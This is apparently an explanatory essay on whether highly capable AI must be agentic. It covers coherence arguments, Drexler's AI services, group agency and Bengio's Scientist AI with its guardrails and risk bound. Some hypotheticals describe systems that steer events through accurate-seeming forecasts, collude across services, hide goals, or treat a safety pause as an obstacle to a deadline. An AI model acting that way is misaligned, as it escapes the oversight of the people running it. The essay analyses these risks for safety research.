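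A reviewer who later judged the post for a collection of the year's best work agreed with its central claim but found it obvious, and voted against including it. The reviewer listed several ways a system might succeed at long tasks without becoming dangerous. It could want to finish the task but want even more to act with integrity. Its desire to finish could take a form that never makes betraying its users attractive. People could also stay in the loop and decline to build systems that complete long tasks alone. The first two options would make agents safer without separating capability from agency, and that may turn out to be more useful than separating them.

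Nobody in the discussion had a good test for whether a system was an agent in the worrying sense. One participant gave 70 per cent odds that by December 2025 an AI system would write novels that raters liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore, and expected it to do this without pursuing goals from one situation to another. Others objected that raters could measure how well the novels were liked, but there was no way to measure whether the system pursued goals, which was the subject of the dispute.

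### Consistency and the money pump

Coherence arguments are more ambitious than Gwern's or Soares's, because they are meant to show from logic alone that a capable system must behave like an agent. They start with what happens to someone with inconsistent preferences.

Suppose an automated buyer rents computing capacity in one of three cities. It prefers Oslo to Lisbon, Lisbon to Dublin, and Dublin to Oslo, and it will pay €1 to move to a city it prefers. It starts with a contract in Oslo and €100. A trader offers it Dublin in exchange for Oslo and €1, and it accepts. It then accepts Lisbon for Dublin and €1, and Oslo for Lisbon and €1, which leaves it back in Oslo with €97. After 33 such rounds, it has €1 left and the same contract it started with.

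This is a money pump, and the buyer has followed what economists call a dominated strategy. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* defines a strategy as dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Here, refusing every offer would have left the buyer with the same contract and €99 more.

No assignment of numbers can represent the buyer's preferences. If u(Oslo) is greater than u(Lisbon), and u(Lisbon) is greater than u(Dublin), then u(Dublin) cannot be greater than u(Oslo). For consistent choosers there is a famous positive result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

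$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of a gamble, and pᵢ is the probability of xᵢ. The buyer violates one of the four conditions, transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The remaining two concern how preferences between gambles depend on the gambles' probabilities and parts.

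The argument for agency then goes as follows:

1. A system that violates the conditions will follow dominated strategies in some situations.
2. Highly capable systems do not follow dominated strategies.
3. A system that satisfies the conditions maximises expected utility.
4. A system that maximises expected utility is directed at a goal.
5. Therefore, highly capable systems are directed at goals.

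Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the fourth premise in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He points out that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function, because one can assign a utility of 1 to a system's entire actual history of behaviour and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches then maximises utility perfectly. So does the buyer if it values having moved from Oslo through Dublin and Lisbon and back, since the €3 then paid for a trip it wanted. Maximising utility therefore doesn't distinguish goal-directed systems from any others.

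To block this, a defender of the argument has to restrict what utility functions can depend on. If they can depend only on outcomes, twitching no longer qualifies and the buyer really has wasted €3. But that restriction assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but holds that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

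*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) is probably the best defence of a connection between capability and agency. Grace argues that coherence puts pressure on the preferences a system actually has, even if an observer could describe the same behaviour with some other utility function. If the buyer really cares about cities and money, it loses by its own standards and has a reason to revise its preferences. This argument is persuasive for a system that already has preferences about outcomes and can change them, but a non-agentic predictor has no such preferences to revise.

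A predictor's beliefs can be incoherent, but correcting them does not give it a goal. Suppose it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 60 per cent. Someone who bet on those numbers would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and the other worth a dollar if it doesn't, and would be sure to lose 20 cents. Changing both estimates to 50 per cent removes the loss and makes the predictor more consistent, without giving it a preference about whether it rains.

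Thornley objects to the first premise. He argues that no theorem shows that a system must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies, and that writers on AI have wrongly claimed otherwise for more than a decade. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the four conditions rather than deriving them from the danger of exploitation, so each condition needs its own money pump, and the usual one for completeness is easy to avoid.

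Suppose the buyer now has no preference between Oslo and Lisbon, and that a €1 discount on either one would not give it a preference. It is like someone who cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music, even after hearing that the medical job pays slightly more. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent buyer would prefer whichever city was discounted. A trader can try to exploit this by offering the buyer Lisbon in exchange for Oslo, and then Oslo in exchange for Lisbon and a €1 fee. If the buyer accepts both offers, it has Oslo again and is €1 poorer.

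The buyer can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down Oslo without a fee when it took Lisbon, so it refuses Oslo with a fee and stays in Lisbon. It avoids a dominated strategy without ever deciding whether Oslo is better than Lisbon. The rule requires a memory, but most capable systems will have one. Over many trades, the rule may also make the buyer behave increasingly as if it had a complete ranking. But the buyer would not have to start with one, and this could be valuable for safety, because a system that likewise had no preference between being switched off today and being switched off tomorrow would have no reason to use resources to bring about either.

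Neither Shah nor Thornley denies that many future systems will have goals. A developer who rewards a model for the results of long tasks will train away wasteful loops like the buyer's, along with much other behaviour that does not produce results. In that case, the model cares about outcomes because of the reward the developer chose, and logic explains only why it pursues them without going in circles.

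### What general agents have to know

In *General agents need world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that a large class of agents cannot become flexible without learning a world model. They define a world model as the probabilities of what will happen next after each possible action. People had long disputed whether a system could become flexible purely by acquiring good habits, without such a model.

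The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. The agent has at least two actions, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules don't change over time. It accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. The theorem also assumes that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0, the agent is as good as possible, and if δ is 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent would.

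Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to goals can work out an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action succeeds half the time, so P is 0.5. A perfect agent that can handle sequences of 21 sub-goals reveals this probability to within about 16 percentage points, and one that can handle 201 reveals it to within 5. An agent that can handle 201 but does only half as well as possible reveals it to within about 7. An agent needs a more accurate world model to achieve more ambitious goals or to fail less often.

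The proof uses a kind of bet. For example, a robot that pushes a sticky door could have a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: by committing to the door opening at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or to its opening more than 60 times. The robot's first move shows which it has chosen, and a competent robot will choose the likelier one. By repeating the test with 65, 70 and 75 in place of 60, an observer can find the number at which the robot changes its choice. If that is around 70, the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes, and the robot's behaviour contained this information even if no one could find it in the robot's circuits. The method needs goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model.

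The theorem does not establish the bundling claim that general intelligence must come with agency. It shows that general agents have accurate world models, which are a large part of general intelligence, but not that every system with an accurate world model is an agent. A printed tide table, for example, contains the same knowledge of the tides that a harbour pilot needs, but it has no goals. Because the theorem is only about systems that already achieve goals, its assumptions don't rule out a system that has an accurate world model and pursues none.

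If anything, the proof suggests a way to separate the two, since it shows how to extract predictions from an agent. An observer who recorded the estimates for every state and action would have a model of the environment with no goals in it. This method is practical only for small environments, and it requires building the agent first.

### Which kind of fixed link each argument would establish

High capability and agency might be linked by definition, because some tasks require agency, because training tends to produce it, or because people choose it. If Gwern's argument from learning is sound, learning as efficiently as possible requires agency. That would be true for every developer, but the agency could be as slight as choosing which dose to test next. His case for fuller agency depends more on speed and on what customers want, so it supports the view that people will choose agents. Even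 that view is disputable, since Eric Drexler has argued that narrow tools will win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

Soares's argument is partly true by definition. If "wanting" just means reliably reaching a target despite obstacles, systems that do this want things, but this doesn't help a scenario planner predict whether they will resist being switched off. Soares and Yudkowsky also claim that training for effectiveness produces drives that go beyond the task. This claim is more informative because it concerns a tendency of training methods, so other methods could weaken the tendency and evidence from actual models could count against the claim.

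If coherence arguments worked, they would show that every highly capable system must be an agent, whoever builds it and however it is designed. After the objections of Shah and Thornley, only the pressure that Grace describes remains, and it is a tendency that applies only to systems that already care about outcomes. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does prove that a general agent must have a world model. A government could therefore conclude that no one will build a general agent that is ignorant of its surroundings, at least in environments like those the theorem covers. It could not conclude that a machine with an excellent understanding of its surroundings will be an agent, though turning such a machine into one might require adding only a goal, a way of searching through plans and permission to act.

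## Intelligence supplied as separate services

Different people or organisations can also control the parts that would turn a knowledgeable machine into an agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI organised this way and calls it Comprehensive AI Services. Together, Drexler's services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including AI research, but no single system would need lasting goals. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, when most AI still consisted of separate programs for different jobs.

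### Tasks that end

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's model starts with single tasks and works up to general intelligence:

1. Each task has a limited purpose, budget and duration. Once a system has translated the page or designed the bracket, it is finished.
2. Developers build a system for each task, test it and release it as a fixed version. They improve it by gathering data from all its copies and training a new version elsewhere, so no copy has to modify itself.
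3. AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing training methods and laying out chips. As AI gets better at human tasks in general, it will take over more and more of these.
4. Eventually there is a service that develops new services. It discusses a request with the client, suggests designs, builds and tests a system, and upgrades it after release.
5. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent, because it can produce a system for nearly any new task.

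A client could order an agent from this collection of services, perhaps to run a warehouse, but agents would be one product among many and progress would not depend on them. Drexler argues that the services that develop other services improve one another in a loop, which avoids an infinite regress in which each service needs an earlier one to build it.

Drexler expects these systems to stick to their tasks because other activities would use up time and computing power. A translation program that spent its time acquiring more computers would translate more slowly, and developers who select for fast, accurate translation would discard it. But a task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might convert every available resource into chess-playing machinery.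 Chess is a narrow subject, but the goal of playing "the best possible game" sets no limit on time or hardware. If the program had only ten seconds to find a good move, a plan that took a week would not help it.

The argument from cost also depends on developers measuring the cost of each job. If they instead reward a system for a company's profits over a year, extra resources help the system, and Drexler warns that autonomous corporations maximising profit could create enormous risks.

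### Broad knowledge without a lasting goal

Translation is Drexler's main example because it can use almost unlimited knowledge. A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to know some chemistry, and a translator of novels has to understand why people do things. But however much knowledge a translation program uses, it takes in text in one language, returns text in another and stops. What it has learned about psychology might in principle help it manipulate readers, but training rewards it only for translating well.

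Drexler points to Google's translation systems of 2016. Researchers trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more adjustable numbers (278 million) than a network for one pair, and its translations came reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network whatever language they were in, which suggests that it had learned to represent meaning, though it had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given.

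This is good evidence that a system can learn more about the world without acquiring goals, but translation is an unusually favourable case. The source text contains most of what the program needs, and the program never has to run an experiment or try again later. Drexler says it is an open question how many other tasks can be handled the same way.

In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler argues that the word "intelligence" has misled people into expecting a single agent. People call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An expert with amnesia who could learn nothing new could still be brilliant at solving problems. Healthy people always learn as they act, but AI developers routinely separate the two. They can run a finished model on thousands of machines without changing it while they train its successor. Drexler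 concludes that intelligence is a resource and not a being, so the important question is how people should use AI, rather than what AI will do to them.

Separating learning from action removes the danger that a system will change after its developers have tested it, but it doesn't remove agency. A finished chess program, for example, still plays to win even though it learns nothing from its games.

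### The forklift argument

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write software and give medical advice. He has since conceded that this considerably weakens his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He also thinks general agents may be easier to develop than he had assumed, and that people will probably build them.

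The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that even a general language model can be a resource in roughly Drexler's sense, and compared it to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than a champion who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres, but Barak and a forklift together are stronger than she is. Strength can therefore be treated as a property of the whole system, including the machine, and he suggested treating intelligence the same way.

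Barak bases his argument on how developers trained the models of the time. He roughly estimates that pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took 99.9 per cent of the computing power that went into a chatbot like GPT-3.5. Pretraining involves trillions of small adjustments, which would be impossible if the model had to act in the world and wait for the result before each one. Barak infers that most of the model's competence comes from a process that does not train an agent. Later training and users' instructions add a thin layer that can turn the pretrained model into a chatbot or an agent.

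Barak accepted that people would build agents on top of these models. He thought the forklift picture mattered because many agents, human and artificial, could use the same model. That makes a future with many competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though he did not claim the former would be safer.

A training stage's share of computing power is a poor measure of how much it contributes. Surgeons spend far more years at school than in surgical training, but their schooling alone doesn't qualify them to operate. Unlike a forklift, a network trained on human writing has learned to imitate people with plans, and it will play the part of an agent if asked. Barak's estimate also predates developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, so models may now get more of their competence from training that rewards results.

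### Dividing an agent into four parts

Agency can be divided into four parts, which suit services better than Bengio and colleagues' three pillars because they split intelligence into situational awareness and planning capacity. The other two parts are goals and implementation capacity, or the ability to act. A gardener's goal might be ripe tomatoes by August. Her implementation capacity includes her hands, tools and money. Her situational awareness includes knowing that the soil is dry and that frost is forecast for Tuesday. Her planning capacity lets her work out, from the goal and the situation, that the seedlings should stay indoors until Wednesday.

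One person usually supplies all four, but people often divide them up:

- A client who sees a career coach keeps the goals, knows the situation and does the acting. The coach supplies only planning.
- A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment at home supplies planning and much of the situational awareness. The patient supplies the wish to get well and takes the pills.
- Someone who commissions a website supplies the goal. The designer works out the details and builds the site, without needing to know why the client wants it.
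- The executor of a will supplies everything except the goals, which come from someone who has died.

Companies divide agency too. A listed company has a legal purpose, a board that makes plans, and employees who tell the board what is going on and carry out its decisions.

Coaches and executors have goals of their own, and clients rely on them to set those goals aside. Some coaches and executors don't, which is why there are rules about conflicts of interest. An AI system that supplied only planning might, like a route-finding program, have no goals to set aside. But it may be hard in practice to train a strong general planner without giving it some goal, and developers could deliberately build in a preference for their own products.

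Dividing an agent up also has drawbacks. Someone has to give the planner the goal and the relevant facts, and knowing which facts are relevant is a large part of situational awareness. For example, a coach who doesn't know that a client's mother is ill may recommend a job abroad.

### A drug trial run by services

Suppose that a company wants to know whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. It could divide the work like this:

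| Component | Who or what supplies it | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The company, within the regulator's rules | What the trial should find out, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Situational awareness | A monitoring service that reads test results and patient records | Which records it may see |
| Planning capacity | A design service that proposes and simulates trials | Which design to use, and whether to change it |
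| Implementation capacity | Clinics, nurses and a scheduling service | Whether to take part, and whether to treat a given patient |

The design service calculates that a trial with 400 patients has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect the company hopes for, and that one with about 540 has a 90 per cent chance. It also estimates the cost of each. Drexler suggests training advisers like this on how well a plan would work if adopted, rather than on whether the client adopts it, so that training does not reward them for being persuasive. The company chooses the larger trial, and an ethics committee approves it.

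Three months later, the monitoring service finds signs of liver damage in 9 of the 270 patients taking the drug and in 2 of the 270 taking a placebo. The design service lists the options: continue the trial, lower the dose or pause. An independent safety committee decides to pause, and the scheduling service cancels the next appointments. The services can do all of this without having the drug's success as a goal.

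Drexler discusses biomedical research because other writers had used it as a warning. An earlier draft of a paper by Nate Soares described a superintelligent system that, if given the task of curing cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would build a single machine to do biomedical research as a single task. The research involves many skills, and the law requires people to oversee experiments on patients. Oversight is therefore part of the task, so a system that avoided it would be doing the task badly.

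Drexler expects people to hand decisions to AI systems when speed matters, such as when to launch a defensive missile, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves. An AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them. In the trial, the safety committee might approve in advance a rule that automatically stops treatment when a patient's blood pressure falls too low, but it would still decide about liver damage itself.

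Soares says any long project must keep returning to its goal after every setback. The trial does, but the persistence comes from the people running it. Suppose the company replaces them with a scaffold and tells it to finish the trial by December. When patients start to drop out, the monitoring service reports it, the design service finds the best way to keep them, and the scheduling service carries out the plan. When the liver results arrive, the scaffold may treat a pause as one more threat to the deadline. The services have not changed, but the whole system now meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning.

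### When a collection is an agent

Drexler anticipated this objection. He says that people who discuss AI safety have wrongly assumed that one can, should or even must treat a system made of rational agents as a single agent. Services may compete, for instance when one proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one set. A client can also consult a service and then its rival, which would be impossible if the two were one agent.

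These are good reasons to reject the claim that a collection of services must be an agent. They don't show that it never is one, and Drexler doesn't really hold that view. He grants that people could combine services into agents of any kind, that interactions between services could produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

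The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups of people, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares such groups with AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that can affect the social world. His three conditions for being an agent amount to having beliefs, having desires and being able to act on both, none of which requires a single brain or a single program.

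List and Pettit also draw the opposite conclusion from Drexler's point about combining preferences. Suppose three services assess a drug that should go on sale if and only if it is both effective and safe. The first judges it effective and safe, the second effective but unsafe, and the third safe but ineffective. Two of the three then judge it effective, two judge it safe, and two conclude that it should not go on sale. The majority answers contradict one another even though each service is consistent.

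To be consistent, the group has to overrule a majority on something. If it votes only on effectiveness and safety and then applies the rule, it will approve a drug that two of its three members would reject. The group then has a view of its own, which nobody could discover by counting the members' verdicts on the drug. For List and Pettit, this kind of independence from the members is what makes a group an agent. Many groups never reach this point, because they don't resolve their contradictions and so have no settled view to act on.

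Competition between the parts doesn't rule out group agency either. Political parties fight each other and departments compete for money, but asking what a state or company wants is often a useful way to predict what it will do. Philosophers still disagree about whether such groups are agents in any deeper sense. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research into how humans evolved to coordinate their intentions.

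Drexler makes a different comparison, to the global economy, which accumulates resources and improves its technology much as a power-seeking agent would. He attributes this to many local incentives and thinks the economy has no more of a will than an ecosystem does. That seems right about the economy, which has no budget, board or way to adopt a plan. A company has all three, and so would a collection of services with a coordinator that kept a goal, received reports and gave orders. Drexler's model includes services that coordinate other services, so the collection could become an agent through one of them.

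### Telling the cases apart

List and Pettit prefer whichever theory of a group makes its behavior easiest to predict and influence. Planners can take the same approach to AI without settling what groups really are. In the drug trial, someone could start by finding out where the goal is stored and who can change it. When people run the trial, each service receives a job and stores nothing afterwards. The scaffold stores the December deadline across all the jobs, and it may have no instruction about whose objections should override that deadline.

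Obstructing the system, preferably in a simulation, would be more informative. If an engineer switches off the part that recruits patients, an ordinary collection of services stops recruiting and reports an error. An agent is more likely to find another way, perhaps by hiring an outside recruitment firm or loosening the rules about who can take part. A workaround that nobody specified would be much stronger evidence of agency than a backup server taking over, which would be weak evidence because engineers routinely plan for it.

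Drexler's point about consulting rivals suggests that the engineer could also test the service that looks for safety problems by giving it the same liver results twice, once with the deadline and once without. If its verdict changes, it is no longer an independent critic. Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion by using many different services, giving each only the information it needs, and letting none remember earlier jobs. A developer who builds every service from copies of one language model with a shared memory loses most of those protections.

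The human decisions need checking too. A safety committee that has approved 500 recommendations in a row, each within a few seconds, is probably not deciding anything, so the trial works much as it would under the scaffold. Testing the services one at a time would not reveal this, because they behave the same way whether or not the committee reads their recommendations.

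## Training a predictor that has no goals

Even if an agent is divided into services, developers still need a way to train a very capable component without giving it goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, thinks a different kind of training could do this. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI that he and his colleagues had proposed earlier that year.

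That proposal, by Bengio and colleagues, contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mid-2026) added a formal argument, with requirements for the design and a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no preference about the effects of its predictions.

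### Earlier question-answering oracles

An oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky's tool was similar, and Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle in a 2012 paper. Researchers in this tradition mostly asked how to contain a finished superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues want to contain the system from the start of training, so that it is unlikely to form preferences at all.

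Containment is difficult partly because even a goal that seems harmless, such as accuracy, can give an oracle a reason to influence events. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year. If an oracle publishes that figure, depositors stay calm and the figure remains correct. If it publishes 99 per cent instead, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank's chance of failing rises to 99 per cent. Both forecasts give the correct probability, but the second has a lower expected squared error, about 0.01 against 0.09, because the outcome is more certain. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in training therefore scores better by publishing the forecast that causes the bank run.

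One early suggestion was to occasionally erase an answer before anyone reads it, and to reward the oracle only for the accuracy of the erased answers. The best forecast is then 10 per cent, because an erased forecast cannot start a run on the bank. As a similar safeguard, the 2025 version of Scientist AI could make predictions about an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect on anything else. But such a forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do read it.

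### Predicting an agent without being one

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that can model how people pursue goals without having goals itself, just as a fraud investigator can understand how fraudsters plan, lie and cover their tracks without wanting anyone's money. It should be able to forecast that a fraudster will forge an invoice next week, and even what will happen if it publishes that forecast, but it should not choose its forecasts to influence what happens. They call such a predictor honest, though its answers can still be wrong if the evidence is thin or misleading.

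In their view, current training methods blur the difference between predicting an agent and being one. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate people, including people who want to protect themselves or get their way. Later training often rewards answers that human judges like, and so rewards answers for their effects on people. Either could produce "implicit agency", their term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises the alternative as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" That requires changes to how developers record the training data, what the network learns to estimate, and which events can influence training.

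### Recording claims as claims

The first step, contextualisation, turns every item of training data into one of two kinds of true statement. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, with details such as the date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. Contextualisation records that the company said so on a certain date, not whether the product is safe. Even accounts of scientific theories count as communication acts. A greeting like "Hello!" can also be recorded this way, because it is true that somebody said it even though the greeting itself is neither true nor false.

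A network trained on such records can treat a threat or a sales pitch as evidence about its author. It has much less reason to adopt the author's aims than a network trained to write the author's next line.

The network also has to learn what is true, although most of its data consists of people's claims. When the data records a claim, Bengio and colleagues require training to consider whether the claim's truth helps explain why someone made it. For example, a company may have called its product safe because the product is safe or because the company wanted to sell it. The network is never given the right answer and has to estimate it from the rest of the data. After training, people can ask it whether the product is safe, instead of what others say about the product's safety.

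This works only if "the product is safe" comes to mean the same thing to the network as it does to people. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because facts are efficient explanations. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain reports by many authors in many languages, whereas explaining the reports by their authors' habits requires a separate explanation for each one. The argument seems strong for chemistry but is weaker where many people make the same mistake for the same reason, since the shared mistake then explains their reports just as efficiently. Bengio and colleagues treat the shared meaning as an assumption that developers should test, for example by checking that the network gives the same answer when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

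### Estimating what is true

The network's task is to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with certain prior beliefs and updating them on the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here y is the statement in question, x is any further information supplied with it, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which favours explanations with short descriptions.

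Suppose the product is a heater with a 50 per cent prior probability of being safe. The company would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent if it were not, so the company's statement that it is safe raises the probability only to about 54 per cent. An independent laboratory then tests the heater and measures no leak, a result that is 90 per cent likely if the heater is safe and 20 per cent likely if it is not. The probability rises to about 84 per cent. The measurement raises the probability far more than the company's claim does, although nobody told the system to distrust companies.

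Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network approximates it. Training reduces an error that is zero only if the network gives the same probabilities as the posterior on every question. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued on this basis that more computing power would make the system more accurate and safer, whereas they thought it tended to make current systems more deceptive. But more computing power only brings the network closer to the posterior. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the network will still fail to predict it.

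The predictor can answer immediately or consider explanations first. If it considers explanations, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, such as the steps in a mathematical proof sketch. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of statements to get the final answer.

### Training that ignores consequences

Once people use the predictor, its answers may move prices or change votes. These effects cannot influence its training, because developers fix the dataset beforehand. Developers also must not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are observed, expected or wanted. This excludes reinforcement learning from users' reactions, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one that turns out best.

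The predictor still learns about consequences, but training penalises it only for predicting an effect wrongly, not for causing one. Developers may later record what happened and train a new predictor on the larger dataset. A company that did this every month, and dropped any design whose answers had upset its customers, would in effect be selecting predictors by the consequences of their answers again, only more slowly.

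The rule is necessary because a predictor can steer events even when all its forecasts are accurate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals whatever probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25 and 75 per cent. The predictor could publish 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above 10. Every forecast would be correct, and the number would drift towards 10 and stay near it.

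Their formal condition uses mirror images. Let σ be any way of swapping future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor with its answers swapped accordingly. Training is consequence-invariant if

$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

for every such σ, where Q → Q′ means that one step of training turns the predictor Q into the predictor Q′. For example, if two vaccines look equally promising in all the existing data, training must correct a predictor that overrates the first just as it would correct one that overrates the second. It cannot go easier on one error because the developers own shares in that vaccine.

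Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself treats mirror images alike. A predictor that did the same could not steer the number towards 10, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process meets the condition. They have not yet worked out exactly how the formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

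### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To define "dangerous", the designers first choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They also add a guardrail, ordinary software that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of H, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of H from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

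Small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds, every one of them passes, but together they take the chance of harm from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The designers therefore set a second limit for all the released answers together. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would exceed that limit according to the posterior. The central theorem is

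$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell describes networks before training, when their parameters are random. If these networks are sorted into bands by their error J, the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step.

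In each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most R_shell, and the fraction during training is at most C_bad times that, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, which proves that it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the limit rises to one in ten, and at a billion it reaches one, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. Dangerous predictors can therefore be extremely rare at the start and still be a likely result of training.

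Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make 100 healthy users severely ill. For this to happen, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

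Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A network that had learned one falsehood, for instance that flattery never harms anyone, might make all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band had learned this falsehood, the dangerous fraction would be about 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare.

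Even if R_shell is tiny, the argument still depends on training not concentrating on dangerous predictors. Training often makes very rare kinds of network far more likely. Hardly any random network can translate French, yet training reliably finds ones that can, because better translations lower the error. Predictors within a band all have about the same error, so error can't explain why training would find the dangerous ones. C_bad is large only if training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones that are equally accurate.

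Bengio and colleagues compare a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack. A search finds the needle reliably only if it gets some signal that it is getting closer, and consequence-invariant training provides no such signal. That is a good reason to think training won't directly select for dangerous predictors, but it might still favour them as a side effect. A general-purpose planner inside the network could help it predict chess players, companies and thieves, so training might find networks with planners more easily than equally accurate ones without. Such a planner would be harmless as long as it only simulated other people's plans, but dangerous if it started choosing the network's own answers for their effects. Nobody knows how often training would produce a planner that did this.

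To look for warning signs, researchers could compare predictors with the same error to see whether anything that guides training, such as the slope of the error, also indicates which predictors are dangerous. If it did, C_bad might be large. They could also search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

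A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior behind the same guardrail. But this result does not cover a predictor whose training stopped early, and it assumes that the posterior is safe to deploy.

### Hidden goals, self-fulfilling forecasts and unspoken knowledge

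A network might contain a process with its own goal that predicts accurately only because accuracy helps it reach that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process can do harm only by changing the network's answers. The changed answers would differ from the posterior in a coordinated way, so the predictor would be one of the rare dangerous ones already included in the theorem. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier answers.

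The first reply is correct, but it brings back the question of how large C_bad is. The second helps less than it seems to, because a network can be consistent without a memory. If it underestimates the same hazard every time it comes up, its mistakes will reinforce one another.

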